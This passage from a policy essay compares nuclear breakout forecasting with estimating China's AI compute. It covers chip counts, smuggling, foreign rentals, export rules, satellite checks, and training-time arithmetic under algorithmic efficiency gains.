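Montgomery's later essay makes much of the opposing case, which is that access to a technology doesn't guarantee that a state can make it work. Plans leave out what the designers learned by practice, and many states lack the engineers, factories or competent management to fill the gaps. His main example is the network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. Khan's customers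 also used similar parts, which helped intelligence agencies follow the trade. American and British agencies knew about shipments to Libya by 2000, and in 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying parts to be intercepted. Montgomery argues that the spread of centrifuges ultimately slowed proliferation. The Wilson Center also reports his observation that every other country has taken longer to develop nuclear weapons than the Manhattan Project did.

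This is a good argument that controls and detection delay importers, but it does not really refute Kemp. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the design Pakistan eventually used took six years, compared with an average of two years for simpler centrifuges that countries developed themselves. Pakistan might have gone faster without the stolen plans. Montgomery and Kemp agree that imported technology is often a poor shortcut, and differ mainly over how many states could do without it.

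Forecasters have trouble accounting for export controls because nobody knows how much delay they cause. The United States put vacuum pumps on its export control list in April 1946 and blocked a Soviet order. Lowenhaupt says it is unclear whether this slowed the Soviet bomb at all, although it did force Soviet industry to make a wider range of products. In March 1948, analysts nevertheless assumed that the controls were working. Steury thinks this is probably one reason they expected the first Soviet test to be delayed until 1953 or later.

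### Three lessons for AI

*A count of material bounds capacity but does not measure intent.* If the other conditions hold, a count of China's chips could help to show the earliest date by which a Chinese developer could train a certain kind of model. Analysts need other evidence to judge whether anyone plans to train it, and that evidence can be good. Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that nearly 80 percent of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate at first and improved as analysts learned from their failures. An AI forecaster should therefore probably make two estimates, one of what a rival could do and one of what it is trying to do.

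*An unknown second route can make the estimated earliest date wrong.* An estimate based on the leader's way of building a model gives an earliest date only if the rival has no cheaper or less visible way, and DeepSeek's efficient models surprised many American observers in early 2025. Analysts cannot detect such a route from the calculation itself. They can partly protect themselves by looking for evidence that does not depend on the original count and taking any conflict between the two seriously. The Bitterfeld calcium was evidence of this kind, because it did not depend on the ore surveys, but in 1947 analysts used the count to explain the conflict away.

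*Estimates have erred in both directions.* Forecasters cannot fix the method by always assuming that a rival is closer than it looks. That assumption would have made estimates more accurate for the Soviet Union in 1949 but less accurate for Iraq in 2002. In AI, underestimating a rival could lead a government to agree to a pause that is too long to be safe, while overestimating one could persuade it to skip safety work to protect a lead that was already comfortable.

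## Whether compute is a bottleneck in the way fissile material is

The first condition for a breakout estimate is a scarce, essential input. In AI the usual candidate is chips, and what an analyst should count depends on which part of a bomb programme they resemble.

### What corresponds to what

Hendrycks and colleagues liken chips to fissile material, arguing that compute shapes an AI's capabilities much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. An analyst who accepts this should count the chips a state holds and ask whether it has enough. If a chip is instead like a centrifuge, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, the analyst should measure how much work the chips can do in a month. Sastry and colleagues also compare training to enrichment, a comparison that reappears in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under that comparison, the analyst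 should look for finished models.

| Comparison | What to count | What the count shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips as fissile material | Chips a state holds | Whether it has enough |
| Chips as centrifuges | Operations its chips can perform in a month | How long training would take |
| Models as fissile material | Models above some level of capability | Whether it already has the product |

The centrifuge comparison fits chips best, because a number of chips means little without a length of time. If a training run needs C operations, and N chips each perform s operations a second, the run takes

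$$t = \frac{C}{N\,s}$$

The time a training run takes is the number of operations it needs divided by the rate at which the chips perform them. Breakout time is calculated the same way, by dividing the separative work for a bomb by what a state's centrifuges can do in a year. Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, and they assume that training achieves 30 percent of it. On those figures, 20,000 H100s would need 39 days and 5,000 would need 156. The smaller cluster is therefore enough if its owner can wait, whereas a state with only 2 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium cannot make a bomb from it however long it waits.

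### Why chips look like a bottleneck

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on four properties. The first is that compute is detectable. A leading AI data centre holds tens of thousands of chips, covers up to several football fields and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres in the largest size class. But a state could put one underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centres contain ordinary servers, so a satellite image of the building is not enough to tell whether it holds AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how to enforce AI agreements, concludes that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the facility needed for a given capability shrinks.

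Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Third, compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a good way to measure the talent of a research team. The relevant chips are also a distinct class, which made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

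The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, and compute's looks more concentrated than that of most goods under nuclear export controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate those controls, lists dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuits, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Kemp found that most states could build a basic centrifuge without controlled parts, and it is hard to imagine that most could do the same with a leading AI chip.

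These properties mostly explain why a regulator would choose to target compute rather than data or algorithms. They don't show that a developer needs a lot of compute, which the first condition requires, but other evidence suggests it. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and say that leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. Sastry and colleagues add that the first groups to replicate GPT-3, an influential OpenAI model from 2020, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from groups that did.

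A compute shortage can also stop a company from selling a model it has already trained. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model because it lacked the compute to meet demand (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

### Which objections matter for a forecast

The AI Frontiers commentary claims that AI has no real equivalent of enriched uranium, and cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China as evidence. It also argues that today's concentrated supply chain is temporary, because export controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to build their own, and that slightly worse chipmaking expertise is already spreading.

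The commentary is about preventing proliferation, and some of its objections matter less for forecasting. If Chinese companies eventually make their own advanced chips, controls will fail, but an analyst forecasting the next two years can add expected production to the existing stock. The stock is harder to count because chips can be smuggled and give off no radiation. Those problems concern the second condition, a countable stock, and would exist even if compute were as necessary as uranium.

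Another objection is that civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between the two, because a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. AI has no such line, since a model that helps a chemist design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They are right about AI, but they probably overstate the nuclear contrast. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes more than half the work of making it weapons-grade, so Iran's civilian stock always counted towards its breakout time.

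An analyst can treat civilian chips similarly, as a reserve that a government could redirect, but it is hard to know how much this would add. Most of the work AI chips do is running models for customers. Sastry and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate, published in 2021, that put this share at 80 to 90 percent. If that were true of a rival's chips today, moving all of them to training would multiply its training capacity by five to ten, but it would also shut down every AI service in the country. An estimate of breakout time that ignores this reserve could be far too long, while one that includes all of it assumes that the government would accept the loss of those services.

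The fact that training does not use up chips is not much of an objection either, since enrichment doesn't use up centrifuges.

AI Frontiers argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Broadly, the value of compute also rises gradually with the amount a developer has, so less compute still gets them something useful. This is the biggest difference between compute and fissile material.

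### Critical mass and graded returns

In a small lump of fissile material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, and above a certain amount, called the critical mass, the reaction can sustain itself. Designers can lower the critical mass by compressing the metal or surrounding it with a material that reflects neutrons, which is partly why experts disagree about how much a bomb needs. But a state with much less material than its design requires gets no nuclear explosion.

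Nobody can make a bomb without fissile material or an AI system without compute. But fissile material also has a sharp minimum below which the producer gets nothing, and compute does not. The comparison with a bomb's yield obscures this difference, because yield varies with the amount of material only once there is enough for an explosion.

Part of the evidence that models improve gradually with compute comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of training many models of different sizes. They relate a model's error in predicting text to its size and to the compute and data used to train it. The error falls smoothly as each increases, so a developer with a tenth of the compute gets a somewhat worse model.

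A model can improve smoothly at predicting text without improving smoothly at every other task. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that performance on particular tasks can jump suddenly as models grow. Some researchers attribute many of these jumps to how the tasks are scored. If a maths problem earns a point only for an exactly correct answer, a model whose answers get steadily closer will appear to make no progress and then improve suddenly. Others reply that many tasks that matter have no partial success. An attempt to break into a network, for example, either succeeds or fails, and a near miss may be of very little use.

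Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) partly support both sides. They concern the compute a finished model uses on a task, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text it reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI gave the same models increasingly large token budgets. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. The success rate on cybersecurity tasks also rose steadily with larger budgets. But about 8 percent of the narrow cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and no model with a budget below 30 million completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

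An individual task can require a minimum amount of compute. Results across many tasks still improve smoothly as compute increases, because each larger budget brings a few more tasks within reach. AISI found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, so a minimum measured this year may be too high next year. More compute doesn't help with every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

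If returns are graded, a shortage of compute should delay a rival without stopping it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this using the "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete. The time horizon and training compute both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill et al. assume that spending on compute also speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. On this model, halving the growth rate of compute would double the time the horizon takes to double, and there is no threshold of compute at which progress begins. The result depends on an assumption that rules out AI progress accelerating through software alone.

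It is also unclear where to set a minimum for training compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The 2023 US executive order on AI accordingly required developers to report models trained on biological data above 10²³ operations, but other models only above 10²⁶, which was more than anyone had used to train a model at the time.

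Three years later, many leading models are still below the higher figure. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ operations. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) drew attention to this statement and worried that treaties based on monitoring compute would miss dangerous projects. A commenter pointed out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the very largest could have used more. Still, 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half months.

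That figure covers only the final model, not the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train it. A rival could need more or less compute, depending on how good its methods are. Analysts can still choose a milestone, assume a method and calculate the compute required, but the answer will depend on the method they assume, whereas the critical mass of uranium is the same whoever owns it.

### A state with many older chips

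A state that cannot buy or make the best chips may still have a great many older ones. If chips were like uranium, the older ones would be like reactor fuel, which cannot be used to make a bomb in any practical quantity. But if chips are like centrifuges, the state can make up for poor machines by using more of them, as Iran did with its IR-1s.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued about this case with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in April 2026. When Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, Huang called it "a lousy analogy". China cannot get ASML's most advanced machines, so its chipmakers rely on an older, 7-nanometre manufacturing process. Huang said this was good enough because it produced chips comparable to the H100's generation, on which companies had trained most current models. He added that China had plenty of cheap energy, so it could connect four or ten times as many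 chips. He thought China had already passed whatever threshold Americans were worried about.

Patel replied with estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. He also said that Huawei's 910C chip had only a third to half the performance of Nvidia's H200, and that the newest chips could move data in and out of memory almost ten times as fast. That speed matters because training divides one calculation among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip waiting for data does no work. Huang answered that Huawei is a networking company and knows how to connect chips. He wants to sell more chips to China, so he benefits if officials believe that controls are futile. But his basic point, that more chips can substitute for better ones, is consistent with the evidence for graded returns.

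Patel did not really dispute it. He agreed that China could eventually train a model like Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. But he wanted American companies to do so first, and he argued that a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. Both points depend on the amount of compute, but neither requires a minimum amount.

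A country with less total compute may still finish a given training run as quickly as the leader. If the leading country trained its best model on 2 percent of its compute over six months, a rival with a tenth as much compute could match the run in the same time by using 20 percent of its own. The rival would have less left for experiments and for running the finished model. An analyst who compared national totals and concluded that the rival was ten times slower would be wrong about the run, though perhaps closer to the truth about the research programme as a whole. To estimate how quickly China could complete a run, an analyst needs some idea of how concentrated its chips are as well as how many it has.

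### A state that rents chips abroad

A state with few good chips of its own may also rent them. Sastry and colleagues say that most AI development uses chips that the developer accesses over the internet, and outside China most of the suitable data centres belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules to build Kimi K3. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused it of copying capabilities from an American model. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If Kratsios is right, even a perfect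 count of the chips in China would have missed some of the compute behind the country's best-known model.

Countries also buy nuclear fuel from abroad, but the supplier can choose to ship fuel that is not enriched enough for a bomb. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries, under which its partners receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. A foreign data centre cannot offer compute that trains only harmless models, because training a dangerous model uses the same operations. The customer can then download the trained model.

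However, rented chips are less dependable than owned ones because the owner can cut the customer off. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the effects of Washington tightening its rules in late 2026. Moonshot, which rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, expected that the usual six months between its major models could double. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion weights in November but now might not do so until early 2027 or later. These companies expected delays, whereas a state that loses its foreign supply of enriched uranium before it has enough for a bomb, and cannot make its own, cannot build one at all.

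An analyst should therefore count rented chips when estimating how fast a rival is progressing now, but mostly exclude them when estimating what it could do after a crisis or an open break with a treaty. Foreign providers would probably cut the rival off at that point, unless it could finish training before they noticed.

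## Counting a rival's chips

Until the 2025 strikes, inspectors could report Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Nobody can count China's AI chips nearly as precisely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) around the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate is meant to include every chip the country has obtained by any route. Aqib Zakaria, who produced it, is confident only that it is right to within a factor of ten.

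| Route | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Just over half of the total consists of chips that smugglers brought into China or that are outside the country, and those are the hardest to count.

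The H100-equivalent (H100e) doesn't account for memory. The research group Epoch AI, whose database *AI Chip Owners* uses this unit, calculates it by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Together these chips come to only 224,000 H100e, yet an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. A stock of chips that is small for training can therefore be large for serving customers.

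### Legal imports and domestic production

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. From late 2022 Nvidia made separate models for the Chinese market, so an analyst can assume nearly all of those went to China. China's imports of the older A100 are harder to count because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide.

New licences could quickly make this part of the count much larger. A US rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps licensed shipments of a chip to China at half the number that American customers receive, which gives an analyst an upper bound. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its total.

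Most domestically produced chips are Huawei's. A factory prints the circuits on a silicon wafer, cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and discards the defective ones. The share that works is called the yield. It falls as dies get larger, which is probably why Huawei's newest chip uses dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of 665. Each chip also needs memory, preferably high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. An analyst can estimate the supply of working dies and of memory to see which runs out first.

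In 2026 it is memory. Epoch AI, in an analysis updated in September, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, and gets there by adding up its sources of memory:

- 750,000 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity.
- 430,000 use what remains of a foreign HBM stockpile, plus HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

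The figure for Chinese HBM depends on several further guesses. Epoch assumes that CXMT, the main Chinese producer, raises its HBM output from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, that Huawei gets three-quarters of it, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, the share is only 6 percent. So a forecaster can be fairly sure that Huawei is far behind Nvidia without knowing precisely how many chips Huawei makes.

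Like the calculation for centrifuges, this one multiplies equipment by a rate of output. But about a third of Huawei's chips for 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory, so smuggling makes even the domestic count uncertain. In 2025 American officials put Huawei's capacity for the year at no more than about 200,000 AI chips, whereas Epoch now estimates that it made 800,000. Much of that output used foreign parts, so the officials may have been roughly right about what Chinese factories could make alone, but their figure was far too low as an estimate of China's total supply.

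It is also unclear how much work the chips do in practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch attributes much of Huawei's difficulty to immature software, which may improve as more Chinese companies use it.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the newest detailed estimate of smuggling, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute in China would have been smuggled in.

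Epoch estimated the total in two ways. The first starts from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Most of these chips come from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, traced other diverted chips through six months of public records and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

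Epoch must then guess how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Its central assumption is that investigators have detected 25 percent, a figure it bases partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Leaving aside allegations that may be false, 282,000 H100e in known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 if investigators had detected 80 percent of the trade, and 2.8 million if they had detected 10 percent. Counting the known cases more carefully would not narrow that range.

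Epoch's other method multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each sells. For 2025, Epoch assumes there were between 20 and 200 sellers, most selling between a few hundred and 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the two estimates are not fully independent because they use several of the same cases.

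Earlier estimates were lower and just as uncertain. The think tank CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. Since one court case changed that estimate by 30 percent, it is probably not close to settled.

Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Like the Bitterfeld calcium, this evidence does not depend on the original count. Nvidia's chief executive has maintained that there is no evidence of diversion, but according to Quartz, a senior Commerce Department official directly contradicted him.

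### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and, by its own account, the least certain. Zakaria added up the foreign data centres known to serve Chinese companies, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest known one is a cluster in Malaysia that Oracle runs for ByteDance. All four major American cloud companies declined to say how much of their compute goes to Chinese customers.

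An upper limit is easier to work out but not very useful. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts chips sold to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips set aside for leading American AI companies. That leaves about 9 million available to rent, nearly nine times ChinaTalk's median estimate of what China actually rents.

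Uranium accounting has no close match for rented chips. The nearest is a contract under which a foreign plant enriches uranium for a customer, but that customer receives a shipment that officials can weigh at the border, while a company that rents chips receives a file. Whoever holds uranium also usually controls it, whereas a chip can be in Malaysia, belong to an American company and be used by a Chinese laboratory for a month before going back to other customers. Counting by location, by owner and by user therefore gives three different answers, and a forecaster needs the count by user, which is the hardest to observe. A forecaster could also count the same chips as both smuggled and rented. If Megaspeed's missing chips are elsewhere in South-East Asia serving Chinese customers, they belong only in the rented count.

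American law has encouraged Chinese companies to rent advanced chips. They need a US licence to receive the chips even at their foreign sites, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but until recently they could usually rent the same chips from somebody else. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap by stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026).

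*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rule. Anyone in the world who ships advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of what ChinaTalk estimates China rents.

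Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received the chips. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, unless the user is an American company.

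American officials should learn a good deal from licence applications about who rents what, although outside analysts may never see them. The rule could also quickly make existing estimates obsolete. Although the chips would still exist and work, China could lose access to hundreds of thousands of H100e within months if providers cut off their Chinese customers. That is why Moonshot expects longer gaps between its models.

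### Checks from satellites, power and demand

Analysts can use satellite images to estimate a data centre's power and tell whether it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. AI chips need a lot of cooling, so Epoch estimates each building's power from its cooling equipment. It leaves out one of the site's three zones, which has too little cooling equipment for AI. To tell whether a building is running, Epoch looks for water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside, and coloured smears on the fans. The smears appear when the blades are turning, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments.

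By August 2026 three buildings were operating, with 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch converts this into 81,000 H100e, about 7 percent of its estimate for the largest AI data centre in the United States.

The conversion depends on knowing which chips are inside. Epoch believes, partly from company disclosures, that they are Huawei's 910B and 910C. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so an analyst who saw the same cooling equipment and assumed H100s would estimate about 133,000 chips, nearly two-thirds too many. The method also covers only one site at a time. Horinger accounts for less than a tenth of ChinaTalk's figure for domestic chips, and smugglers' customers may well prefer smaller, less conspicuous buildings.

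The estimate can also be checked against how much compute China appears to use. In ChinaTalk's companion analysis, Nick Corvino estimates that serving every chatbot, business customer, recommendation system and surveillance camera in China keeps about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Allowing for idle time raises this to 431,000, and training adds another 128,000. Corvino assumes that these roughly 558,000 chips are only 20 percent of the stock, since many are in transit, in reserve or between jobs. That gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's total, although the two did not compare their work until they had finished.

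The match is less impressive than it looks because the 20 percent figure comes from conversations and common estimates, and Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. The estimate would be 5.6 million H100e at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. The calculation is better at suggesting a minimum, because China cannot be doing all this work with many fewer than 558,000 H100e unless the estimates of the work are too high.

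### Why uranium is easier to count

Inspectors do much better with uranium because governments have to tell them where it is. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how IAEA inspectors check these declarations by counting containers, tipping them to feel whether they are full, weighing them, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. They then seal the containers or put cameras on them, so that on the next visit they only have to check that nobody has touched the material. A false declaration can also be useful, because a government that has to give details is more likely to contradict itself. For example, Syria said it had bought a large quantity of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed it as being for filtering acid.

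Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. Undetected violations would not appear in that record, which weakens it as evidence. The IAEA's older system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, although all of the weapons programmes involved became known or ended before producing a bomb.

Inspectors could probably count declared chips at least as easily as uranium, by walking through a data centre and checking serial numbers, but China declares no chips to inspectors. The nearest thing to a declaration is a speech on a Chinese government website, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. It puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.8 million if it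 refers to 8-bit. ChinaTalk's own figure, which excludes rented chips, is 1.8 million. An inspector could settle the count by asking which arithmetic the speech refers to and visiting a few sites.

The second condition therefore fails for China today mainly because there is no agreement to declare and inspect chips. With such an agreement, the condition might hold about as well as it does for uranium. Rented chips would remain a problem unless the countries hosting them joined too.

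### From chips to training time

The formula for the length of a training run turns a chip count into a date. Suppose a rival has 200,000 H100e for a training run, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice (the utilisation), the figure that Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, also assume. In a day of 86,400 seconds the chips perform

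$$200{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 7 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 took, would need about 145 days.

The speed in this example is roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 8-bit, so a developer training entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation would finish in about half the time.

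Any error in the chip count carries straight through to the date, because the time is inversely proportional to the number of chips. Applying the proportional errors in the published ranges to the 200,000 chips gives:

| If the count is as uncertain as | True number of chips | Days for the run |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's total for China | 129,000 to 343,000 | 225 to 84 |
| Epoch's estimate of smuggling | 88,000 to 485,000 | 329 to 60 |

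Given the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's total, the estimate of "about five months" could be anywhere from under three months to more than seven, which is a wide range but still useful.

Uncertainty about how many of a country's chips are available for the run is a bigger problem than uncertainty about the total. Corvino's estimate implies that China's dedicated training pool is 128,000 H100e, less than 5 percent of its total of 2.8 million. The run would take 226 days if that whole pool worked on one model, and about 10 days if all 2.8 million did. The first figure is more than 20 times the second, while the high end of ChinaTalk's range for the total is less than three times the low end.

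The 10-day figure is unrealistically short. It would require every company in China to hand over its chips, and someone would have to link them across hundreds of sites, even though the Nvidia and Huawei models do not work together easily. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data that far. That seems too pessimistic, since a company can do the whole run on a big enough foreign cluster and send home only the finished model, as the White House says Moonshot did in Thailand. But the delay is a good reason not to treat chips in Malaysia and Inner Mongolia as one machine. Horinger alone would need almost a year for the run, even using all 81,000 of its H100e.

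A government could close part of the gap by forcing companies to pool their chips. Berg and Ho estimate that putting US compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. Nobody seems to have published a similar figure for China, though one would probably be more useful to a forecaster than another estimate of China's total compute.

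## Why a given amount of compute does not yield a given capability

Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 170 separative work units (SWU), whoever does it. Iran's newer centrifuges do more SWU a year than its first ones, so they finish sooner, but the total work required per kilogram is the same as it was in 2015.

The third condition for a breakout estimate is a known conversion rate like this one. In AI, the rate at which compute turns into capability changes every year and differs between companies, most of which keep it secret.

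### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) measured its improvement by how much the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year.

They first needed a scale of capability that would outlast individual benchmarks. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then fitted one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark. A model scores about 50 percent on a benchmark when the two numbers are equal. Next, they assumed that for a fixed training recipe a model's capability C rises with the logarithm of its training compute F:

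$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same capability fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

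This estimate is shaky because k comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a yearly factor of 4, Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable models, gives a factor of 9.

Suppose a task needs a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today. After a year at the central rate, training a model that can do the task would take 10²⁷ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶, operations. With 200,000 H100e, the training time would fall from 145 days to 24.

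| Yearly factor | Operations needed after a year | Days on 200,000 H100e | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁷ | 145 | Never |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 24 | 15 months |
| 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 16 | 13 months |
| 50 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 | 7 months |

Uncertainty in ChinaTalk's chip count changed the estimated length of this run by less than a factor of three, but uncertainty about algorithms changes it by a factor of 50 after only one year.

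A developer with few chips may also finish sooner by waiting, because compute requirements fall over time. With 10,000 H100e, the run would take almost eight years if it started today. If the developer waited 18 months and could then use methods about 15 times as efficient, the run would take about six and a half months, so the model would be ready in about two years. A state with too few centrifuges gets no similar benefit from leaving them idle, because enriching the uranium will take just as much work next year.

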